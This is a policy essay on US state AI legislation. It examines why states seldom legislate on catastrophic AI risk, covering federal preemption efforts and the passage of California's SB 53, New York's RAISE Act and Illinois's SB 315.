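The case that won over some of Idaho's legislators came from a different program. It did not show that the court software was biased, but it made the general problem of unaccountable algorithms familiar and local. Legislators may not, then, have rejected the bias argument simply because they thought it was wrong. Five years later, state task forces named unfair discrimination more often than any other risk, so officials can fairly quickly stop treating a risk as theoretical.

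The experiment, the survey and the Idaho law all predate ChatGPT. Legislators today know far more about AI, have heard from more lobbyists and have constituents who use it daily. Jacobson and colleagues think AI has become more partisan since then. Legislators probably still respond to stories, but the 2022 opinions are out of date.

### What voters worry about

Legislators also listen to voters, who may worry about a risk without wanting their representatives to spend time on it. The journal article *Projecting Tomorrow's Challenges* (2025) criticizes agenda-setting research for treating importance and urgency as the same thing. A voter could consider AI the greatest danger of the next 30 years and still want the legislature to work on housing costs this spring.

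Some state legislators have cited public worry as a reason to act. Their open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, listed loss of control among people's concerns, alongside deepfakes, unfairness and threats to critical infrastructure. It cited a 2023 Pew Research Center finding that 52% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, while 10% were more excited than concerned. These figures are about AI in general, so they don't measure how many voters feared a catastrophe or would have ranked it above the other worries in the letter.

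A legislator may hear from a fairly narrow group of voters. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) summarizes a study of more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021. State lawmakers' attention followed the concerns of constituents in general, but especially those of partisans who follow state politics closely. Members of Congress also had a strong influence, state news media had a moderate one, and presidents and national news outlets had little. Although tweets measure what lawmakers talk about rather than how they vote, the findings suggest that a widespread but quiet fear of AI catastrophe would affect state legislators less than a few hundred organized parents would.

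What the public worries about can matter as well as how much it worries. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared nearly 4.9 million public tweets about AI with 1,477 from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019. Public attention to AI, particularly its economic side, tended to come before attention from Congress, but public attention to its ethical side did not. State legislators may behave differently, but the study is a reason to doubt that rising worry about catastrophe would by itself lead to legislation.

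### Do legislators simply think it is unlikely?

The main alternative to agenda-setting theory is that legislators have heard about catastrophic risk and either don't believe in it or think it too improbable to spend time on. Migineishvili and colleagues themselves describe such scenarios as low-likelihood, and a busy legislator could reasonably agree. If so, agenda-setting theory isn't needed to explain why legislators ignore the risk.

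Some legislators have considered catastrophic risk. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes a private chat called "Frontier AI Legislators", in which Democratic state lawmakers share bill language and compare notes on industry lobbying. Washington's task force described California's law on catastrophic risk in its 2025 report and then moved on to other subjects. Its members must have known about the issue by then, but they didn't say how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

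Other legislators may have heard little about catastrophic risk. CSG West's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), an account of a briefing for legislators from western states, lists sessions on biased and opaque systems, education, young workers and data centers. A session on reducing risk recommended safety testing and outside evaluation, which could apply to dangerous capabilities or to an ordinary hiring tool. Legislators who rely on briefings like this one could learn a lot about AI without forming an opinion on catastrophic risk.

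Disbelief also doesn't fit the fate of the bills very well. If most legislators thought the risk imaginary, frontier bills should fail more often than other AI bills once introduced. They didn't in 2025, though there were too few of them to prove much. Few legislators introduced one, which is what one would expect if most had never given the subject much thought, or if most thought it wasn't worth a bill.

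A survey could distinguish between the explanations by asking legislators separately whether they have heard of the risk, how likely they think an incident with more than 50 deaths is in the next ten years, where they rank the risk among AI issues, and whether they consider it the state's job. Pollsters usually merge these questions. Legislators who put the chance at one in a million rank the risk last because they doubt it will happen. If they put the chance at one in twenty and still rank the risk last, the better explanation is limited attention or a view that Congress should handle it.

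An experiment would give stronger evidence of whether legislators neglect catastrophic AI risks because they haven't paid attention to them or because they don't believe in them. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 members of a southern state legislature on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and chose four at random for each member, so that he could compare the positions of members who had and had not been briefed on a bill. Researchers could do the same with a frontier safety bill, and ask members before and after how likely they think a catastrophe is. Lack of attention would be the better explanation if briefings produced more sponsors without changing those estimates, while disbelief would be the better explanation if only the members who raised their estimates became sponsors.

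Legislators' reactions to new evidence would also help explain why they attend to other AI risks first. If they doubt catastrophic risk for good reasons, a convincing laboratory test should make them take it more seriously, even if no one is hurt. Agenda-setting theory implies that most would overlook the test and respond to a smaller harm with a victim they could name.

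## Is catastrophic AI risk a matter for the states?

State legislators could take catastrophic AI risk seriously and still not legislate on it. They might think it is the federal government's job, lack the staff to write a competent law, or fear what the federal government would do to a state that passed one.

Fear of federal intervention can't be the main reason state governments rarely address catastrophic AI risk. Congress first came close to blocking state AI laws in mid-2025, and by then almost all of the task forces that Migineishvili and colleagues studied had issued their reports, most of which didn't mention catastrophe. Federal pressure could still explain why so few states have acted since.

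### The case for leaving it to the federal government

The Trump administration makes this case most bluntly in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress. It argues that states should not regulate AI development because this is "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". It also wants to stop states from penalizing developers when other people use their models to break the law.

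State borders are a bigger problem for laws on catastrophic risk than for most other AI laws. If an Ohio employer uses a biased hiring tool, most of the victims probably live in or near Ohio, but a pathogen designed with an AI system's help could reach every state within weeks. A state that acts to prevent such a disaster faces the political opposition of a powerful industry alone and shares the benefit with the rest of the country, so each state has a reason to wait for another to act.

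The federal government also knows more about weapons. It runs the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, and it classifies much of the information a tester would need to judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear bomb. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules on frontier AI, describes how the government has begun to use these advantages. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. In June 2026 the government also used export controls, which no state could do, to keep people who are not US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models.

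Another argument against state regulation is the cost of complying with many different laws. President Trump made this argument in an executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He wrote that 50 sets of rules are especially hard on start-ups, and that some states regulate conduct outside their borders. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complains of "confusing, contradictory, and costly" state laws in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*.

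Some people outside the administration also want a federal role. In *Making AI policy*, a Niskanen Center podcast (Grossmann 2025), Srinivas (Chinnu) Parinandi, a political scientist who studies state AI laws, compared AI to industrial pollution, where states that compete for business may let chemicals flow into their neighbors' territory. He thinks a federal response would be desirable to manage the excesses of that competition.

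### Why states might act anyway

The most common reply is that Congress has not acted. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Congress had still passed no law overriding state AI laws by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

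The administration's framework would have national security agencies learn what frontier models can do and plan for any concerns, but it would not require developers to manage catastrophic risk, and it recommends against creating a new federal regulator. If Congress enacted these recommendations as written, states would lose their authority over AI development and no equivalent federal rule would replace it. Someone who accepts all the arguments about borders and expertise could still object to that outcome.

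Federal testing is a better answer, but it is voluntary for companies. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. CSIS points out that no authority could have forced the company to do this, and that another company might have decided differently. Testing before release also doesn't cover what happens afterwards, when state laws on disclosure and incident reporting continue to apply.

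States also have a general power to protect their residents' safety, known as the police power, and legislators seldom hold back from using it because a federal agency shares the job. For example, publishing AI-generated sexual images of children is a federal crime, but Hayden reports that 45 states have extended their own child pornography laws to cover such images.

The most practical argument for state action is that a large state can bind national companies. California's and New York's main requirements apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Companies of that size operate nationwide, and once one publishes a safety framework to satisfy California, people in every state can read it. CSIS suggests that California's law also had a "lock-in effect", since the New York and Massachusetts bills soon moved toward its wording.

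The revenue threshold weakens the argument about cost, at least for frontier safety laws, because it exempts start-ups from the main duties. The three states also define catastrophic risk almost identically, though some of their rules differ. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, California usually allows 15 days, and Illinois requires a yearly outside audit. But the few companies covered can comply with all three laws by meeting the strictest version of each rule.

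Hayden makes a similar point about AI laws generally. The 33 laws he found with specific rules for AI developers or users came from only 12 states. He doesn't oppose a federal standard, but he prefers one that lets states add stronger protections for children and consumers.

California's reach could also explain why other states have held back. If its law already binds the companies, a legislator in Iowa gains little by passing a copy. But the same reasoning applies to companion chatbots, whose makers also operate nationwide, and 14 states passed laws on them in the first half of 2026, after California and New York did so in 2025.

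It is harder to tell how many legislators sincerely regard catastrophic risk as a federal matter, because officials also ask for federal rules on subjects unrelated to weapons. In 2024, for example, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, said he would prefer a federal framework to his state's law on algorithmic discrimination.

### Do states have the capacity?

Most legislators have small staffs, and frontier AI is a technical subject. The most careful statistical study of what predicts AI lawmaking is *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started from 181 AI bills that NCSL listed for 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law, and estimated how a state's economy, politics and legislature affected its chance of passing its first AI law in a given year. They repeated the analysis with later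 laws included, and again for bills that legislators only introduced.

They measured capacity by legislative professionalism, which reflects legislators' pay, staff and time in session. Professionalism did not predict whether a state introduced AI bills or passed AI laws. States with larger economies and states where Democrats controlled the whole government were somewhat more likely to pass AI laws, but both results were statistically weak. Having a neighbor with an AI law made no detectable difference.

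The economy had a clearer effect. States were less likely to introduce or pass AI bills when unemployment or inflation was higher. Parinandi and colleagues suspect legislators worry that voters may think AI destroys jobs and resent politicians who spend time on it during a downturn.

This result is tentative. It uses the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so it rests on about half a dozen yearly values. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also disrupted legislative sessions. The models also use 15 factors to explain at most 27 laws, so adding or removing a few laws could change the results. For the same reason, the null result on professionalism is weak evidence that capacity makes no difference.

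Parinandi and colleagues also analyzed more than 1,700 votes from 32 final roll calls. Two readers classified bills as consumer protection if they protected the public from misuse of AI or from discrimination. On these bills, Republicans were about 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote yes (84% against 99.8%). On the remaining bills, mostly about economic development, the parties did not clearly differ. Frontier safety laws impose duties on companies, as many consumer protection laws do, so they would probably do better in Democratic states. All three states that have passed one are led by Democrats.

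Later data fit the capacity explanation better. Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, counted AI bills in 43 states in 2023 and 2024 and ranked the states by how professional their legislatures are. California, New York and Massachusetts have some of the most professional legislatures and introduced many AI bills, while Idaho, Kentucky and North Dakota introduced one each. Large exceptions included Virginia, which ranked 33rd for professionalism and 5th for AI bills, and Texas, which ranked 24th and 7th. Langehennig compared raw counts, so states that introduce many bills of every kind would rank high even if professionalism had no effect on AI policy.

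Most early AI bills needed little expertise. Several set up a committee to study AI, and a 2020 Utah law created a partnership between universities and companies. Parinandi and colleagues' results therefore concern whether a legislature can pass any AI law. Writing the first law on models that could help build weapons is much harder, and the long legislative sessions in California, New York and Illinois may well have mattered for that.

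Passing the fourth such law should be easier. A small legislature can now copy California's text, and the state does not need to test models itself, because developers write their own safety frameworks and Illinois relies on outside auditors. Lack of capacity better explains why states had no such laws before September 2025 than why they have passed so few since. A state would still need staff who can judge whether a company's framework is adequate, which may deter states that have none.

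Parinandi put more weight on industry. When Grossmann asked him in an interview why states treat AI as a normal policy problem while the public debates extinction and mass unemployment, he answered that the big companies see AI as a chance to profit, and that discussion of its wider social effects had been pushed aside. He also thinks legislators have trouble finding out what the public wants, and know somewhat more about what companies want.

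Industry influence plausibly explains part of why states rarely address catastrophic AI risks, particularly where they compete for data centers. But if it were the only cause, states would neglect every AI risk that is expensive for companies to address, and they regulated chatbots quickly.

### Federal pressure since 2025

Federal efforts to override state AI laws became serious in 2025. A valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Republicans put a 10-year ban on state AI laws in that year's main budget bill. The House passed the bill with the ban, but the Senate removed the ban at the start of July. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported a second attempt in November. That attempt failed the next month.

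President Trump then acted without Congress. In his December 2025 order he directed:

- the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force, a team of federal lawyers whose only job is to challenge state AI laws;
- the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days, and to deny states that have them part of their money from BEAD, a federal program for extending broadband internet;
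- other agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants;
- the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

The threat to BEAD money covered only "non-deployment" funds, which pay for things other than building networks.

The order particularly threatened frontier safety laws, which work mainly through disclosure. A national standard could replace them. The order also required the Commerce Department to identify laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. But the only state law Trump criticized by name was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

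He also told his advisers not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure, or the state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions applied only to the legislation the advisers were drafting, so the federal lawyers could still sue over, say, a chatbot law. But state legislators could reasonably read them as a list of what the administration would tolerate. The March 2026 framework kept much the same exemptions and also allowed some laws on fraud and consumer protection.

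The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) describes California as the state with the most to lose, because it had passed more AI regulations than any other state since 2016. But Colorado's law came under the most direct attack. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over it, and legislators replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled.

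In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a draft policy statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state laws. Its president, Alan Butler, had similarly objected to Trump's order, saying that a president cannot "eliminate" state laws. As of late November, according to Broadband Breakfast, it was still unclear whether the courts would rule on either dispute before Congress passed a law.

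Congress has since moved toward a bargain. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would require transparency, reports of critical safety incidents, whistleblower protection and a system of independent verification from frontier developers, much like the state laws. In exchange, states could not regulate AI development for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

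In July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate those who use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

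The FRONTIER Act would therefore leave states in charge of most of the risks their task forces named, but limit what they can do about catastrophic risk, which most task forces ignored. Unlike the administration's framework, it would create a federal rule. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and in November Trahan proposed a version that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Under that version, California could continue to set a higher standard for the whole industry.

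### Did the pressure change what states legislate on?

States kept passing AI laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were regulating AI more and more. By Brennen's mid-year count, though, there were about 10% fewer new laws than in 2025, and the number of states that had passed any fell from 39 to 29. He thinks federal pressure may have reduced that number.

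Legislative schedules explain some of that drop. Up to four of the ten missing states had no regular session in 2026, so they could not have passed an ordinary bill regardless of federal action. Two of the four, Montana and Texas, had passed AI laws in 2025. Other states may have had no need to legislate again on subjects they had already covered, such as sexual deepfakes.

Brennen found little sign that Republican-led states, or states with more broadband money at stake, pulled back more than others. Both patterns would be expected if the threats had worked in an obvious way. AI laws had passed in about 61% of the states where Republicans control both the legislature and the governorship, and in 69% of those where Democrats do. The groups are so small that two more Republican-led states passing AI laws would have closed the gap.

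States that had passed AI laws in 2026 had an average of $742 million in BEAD broadband funding, against $921 million for states that had not. One would expect a difference in that direction if the threat worked, but it depends heavily on California, which had not passed an AI law by July 1 but was widely expected to. Brennen calculated that counting California among the states with laws would change the averages to $874 million for states with laws and $780 million for states without. He seems to have swapped the two, because his other figures add up only if the states with laws have the lower average. Either way, the difference shrinks by nearly half. Texas, which has the largest BEAD allocation of any state and held no regular session, also raises the average for states without laws.

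Brennen found a clearer change in subject matter, toward child safety, data centers and consumer protection. Child safety and data centers were on Trump's list of exemptions, and Brennen suggests that the list may have softened the order's chilling effect by showing legislators which topics were safe. He also thinks both topics would have attracted attention without the list.

The evidence supports his caution. The chatbot lawsuits over teenagers' deaths and the first state chatbot laws came before the order. States passed 28 data center laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 27 by the same date a year earlier, but their content changed. For 15 years these laws had mostly given data centers tax breaks. In 2026 Oklahoma required electric companies to make large customers such as data centers cover the costs they create, and Idaho limited the water that data centers can buy for cooling. Rising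 electricity bills would be enough to explain such laws.

State legislators were evidently willing to go beyond the subjects exempted on the December list, because they also regulated AI to protect consumers, which was not on it. States passed at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI, including in Republican-led Iowa and Democratic-led Washington. Connecticut and Nebraska regulated software that adjusts prices automatically.

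Pressure probably had more effect on broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, which Trump attacked by name and which nearly disappeared in 2026. But Polis had asked legislators to rework Colorado's law when he signed it in May 2024, a year and a half before the order, so federal lawsuits may have sped up a retreat already under way.

There are too few frontier safety laws for a test like Brennen's. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order, and Illinois's legislature passed its bill the following spring, so the threat did not deter every state. It may have deterred Republican-led states, where legislators have more to lose by defying a Republican president, and the administration openly opposed a frontier bill in Utah. Brennen's finding that party control made little difference covers AI laws of all kinds, most of which the administration did not object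 to, so it can't show whether Republican legislators would have passed a frontier safety law if the White House had not intervened.

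## How did California, New York and Illinois come to legislate on catastrophic risk?

None of the three frontier safety laws followed an AI catastrophe. California's began with a state senator and a few advocacy groups. Their first bill was so contentious that the governor vetoed it in 2024. He then asked experts for advice and a year later signed a much less strict bill. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, but its governor signed it only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's. Illinois borrowed from both states and added a requirement for yearly outside audits.

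### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024. According to a New York Times story quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten, the idea came from a series of "A.I. salons" he attended in the city in 2023, where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI.

In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and campaigning for it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists three co-sponsors of SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the lobbying arm of an AI safety nonprofit), Encode Justice (a youth movement) and Economic Security California Action (an economic policy group). Astral Codex Ten credits them with much of the bill's detail and support. They and Wiener were the policy entrepreneurs, and they had a proposal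 ready when most states were asking task forces about hiring software and government purchasing.

SB 1047 would have covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to a later California State Assembly staff analysis, it would have required developers to:

- write safety protocols before training a model, and be able to shut the model down completely;
- assess before release whether the model could cause critical harm, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable;
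- hire outside auditors to check their compliance.

If a model caused deaths, injuries or certain other harms, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computation used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offense. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers planned to train a model covered by the bill.

Much of the technology industry fought the bill. The Markup (2024) reported that no other California AI proposal that year drew as much disdain from large technology companies, startup founders and investors. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta said it would deter innovation. More than 130 startup founders joined Y Combinator, a startup investor, in signing a letter against it.

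Some critics attacked the sponsors. Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, mocked their ties to effective altruism, a movement known for its concern that AI could destroy humanity. Fortune (2024) reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to the movement, funds the Center for AI Safety. Catastrophic risk has no victims who could organize a campaign, so donors may have mattered more than they do for most AI issues.

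Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, asked whether startups should be hiring lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks", KQED reported. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that eminent scientists took the risks seriously, and that people could support the bill without believing in a Terminator scenario. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, backed the bill. An Idaho defense lawyer had raised nearly the same objection as Ng in 2019, to a bill on biased court software.

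OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that August to oppose the bill, arguing mainly that states were the wrong regulator. It said that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with weapons, and that states competing with them for scarce experts would weaken the whole effort. OpenAI saw a role for states in problems such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and in helping to build data centers. Most states have divided the work in roughly this way, though that does not show that OpenAI persuaded them.

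Anthropic wrote to the governor on the same day. Wiener had already adopted some of the amendments it requested, including the removal of a planned state agency for frontier models. Anthropic (2024) now thought that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but it was not certain. It expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in perhaps one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. It still worried that the state could sue a company before any harm had occurred.

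The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, before the fight over it peaked. The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate then agreed by 30 to 9, according to a summary by Bustamante.

### Why the governor vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and other members of California's congressional delegation had already criticized the bill, and OpenAI's letter notes that members of the delegation had urged a veto. Newsom (2024) gave these reasons in his message to the Senate:

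- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous.
- It took no account of whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.
- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

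Newsom wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and that a California-only approach might well be warranted. He also noted that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 don't fully explain why he signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 keeps the computation threshold and also exempts smaller companies from its main duties, so it does even less about dangerous models from small developers. Its requirements also don't depend on the setting in which people use a model. The biggest change was a lighter burden on companies, since SB 53 has no ban on releasing dangerous models, no mandatory audits and much smaller penalties. Industry opposition therefore probably mattered more to the veto than his message suggests.

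After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him and said the bill would have stifled innovation. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback but committed to further legislation.

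### What the working group said about risk and evidence

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted AI experts to advise the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

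California's task force was like those in other states but had a very different subject. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) interpreted Newsom's request as mainly about frontier models and left out jobs, data centers and many kinds of misuse. The topics that dominate most task force reports are therefore nearly absent from theirs, which is the clearest sign that a task force's assignment largely determines which risks it writes about.

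They did not estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but wrote that some experts think such harm is decades away and others think it could come within months. They sorted risks by the strength of the evidence, following an international scientific report that Bengio led. The evidence was clear for scams, sexual images made without consent, bias, unreliable output and privacy violations. It was growing but still unclear for large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control. States mostly legislate on the first group and neglect the second, except for job losses.

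The group then argued that legislators should not wait for people to be harmed before acting. It counted modeling, simulation, adversarial testing and comparison with past cases as evidence, along with harms already observed. The members wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. The argument is weaker for AI, because physicists understand bombs far better than anyone understands how much a chatbot would help a would-be terrorist.

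The members admitted that early rules might prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting might leave society unprepared. They called this an "evidence dilemma", a term from the international report. Their way out was to favor policies that produce evidence:

- public disclosure of how companies test their models and manage risk;
- protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who evaluate models;
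- a system for reporting harmful incidents.

They also asked legislators to focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do with, for example, a search engine. SB 53 adopted part of this idea by excluding harm from information available elsewhere.

Much of the group's evidence that the danger had grown since the veto came from the companies. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google warned that one of its models might soon give significant help with major cyberattacks. The group also cited a result in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Companies have some reason to exaggerate their models' capabilities, but less reason to advertise that the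 models are dangerous.

The historical evidence is less balanced. Researchers warned about weak computer security in the 1970s, and in 1988 a student's experimental program spread to between 5% and 10% of all computers on the internet within a day. Tobacco and oil companies hid what their own research showed. The early warnings were right in all of these cases. A fair test would also need cases in which experts predicted a disaster that never came, but the group built none of its main comparisons around one.

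The group endorsed no bill but urged quick action. "Policy windows do not remain open indefinitely," the members wrote, using a term close to Kingdon's.

### SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and reshaped it based on the working group's advice. The law's opening findings cite the group's report and repeat several of its principles almost word for word. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener presented the bill as a way to turn the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law.

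Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill again, joined by the Secure AI Project. The Assembly's analysis listed supporters from well beyond the AI safety community, including the state's labor federation, the University of California, and parents' groups such as Mothers Against Media Addiction. Many of these groups usually work on other AI risks, so the effort to regulate catastrophic risk now had allies who could speak for workers and parents.

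Opponents won large concessions before the final vote. According to the same analysis, amendments in early September:

- removed mandatory audits, which would have started in 2030;
- raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers;
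- dropped whistleblower protection for contractors.

Brookings estimates that the resulting law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still wanted changes. They argued that the state should regulate models according to their risk, whatever the size of the developer, and cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a powerful model. The working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, so the critics were closer to its view on this point than the law is. But covering small developers would have given the bill many more opponents.

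Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, preferring it to SB 1047 because it required disclosure and avoided the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates" (Anthropic, 2025). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, whose precise tests might quickly have become outdated. Anthropic also wanted its competitors to face the same duties, so that none could gain an advantage by disclosing less.

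OpenAI, by contrast, asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or international safety frameworks in place of separate state rules. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, made the request in an August 2025 letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). PYMNTS reports that he meant companies that signed the European Union's code of practice, as OpenAI intended to do. SB 53 met a small part of this request by allowing the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept an equivalent federal rule for incident reports, but it makes no such provision for the European code.

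The Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0. Newsom signed the final bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and said in a press release that it balanced safety with the industry's growth, according to StateScoop.

### New York's bargain

Two Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, sponsored the RAISE Act. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was in some ways tougher than SB 53. It gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. However, it was narrower in that a harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions, while California's law requires only that the developer contribute materially to the harm, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes.

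Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, had until the end of the year to decide. Instead of vetoing a bill, she often negotiates "chapter amendments", which the legislature passes after she signs it (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*).

City & State (2025) reported that she proposed what amounted to a complete rewrite of the RAISE Act. She treated it as her best offer, but legislators refused to accept such a weakened bill. Legislative leaders eventually strengthened her version somewhat, and she agreed to it. Most of the text now follows California's, but New York kept the 72-hour deadline and will have a new state office to receive developers' reports.

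Hochul signed the act on December 19, eight days after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*). She presented her signature as a response to Washington, writing on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". The order may therefore have made signing more attractive to her, but she would have had to decide that month anyway, because her deadline was less than two weeks away.

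In *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), the bill's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, said they had won despite "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms", though they had an interest in emphasizing the strength of their opponents. By the time Hochul signed the bill, much of the industry was content with it. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York technology companies, praised its alignment with California as a step toward fewer conflicting rules, and IAPP reports that OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support.

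### Illinois adds outside audits

Illinois had been considering catastrophic risk for some time. The California working group's survey of state proposals mentioned bills in Illinois and New York that would require developers to publish safety protocols and undergo annual outside audits. Illinois's SB 315, which became the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is therefore more than a copy of California's law.

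The Illinois bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to AnIntent (2026), which cites NBC News. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker announced on May 27, the day of the House vote, that he would sign the bill. He signed it on July 6. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups criticized its liability rules and standards and its possible effects on open-source work.

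Starting in 2028, large developers must hire an independent organization to audit their compliance with the law every year, including whether they keep their published safety commitments. The audits would catch a company that promised a test and then skipped it. They would do less about a company whose promises were weak from the start, because the auditor mainly checks compliance. California has since returned to outside checks, to some extent. California State Senate's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* announced SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks.

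### What the three laws require

The table compares the laws as they now stand. The California column follows the text in AGORA, and Illinois's penalties and dates come from the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). The Illinois reporting deadline comes from a Particle News report published before Pritzker signed the bill.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
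| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Harm threshold | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property losses, in one incident | Same | Same |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on the risks of new models; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; disclose risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it; disclose risks; protect whistleblowers |
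| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
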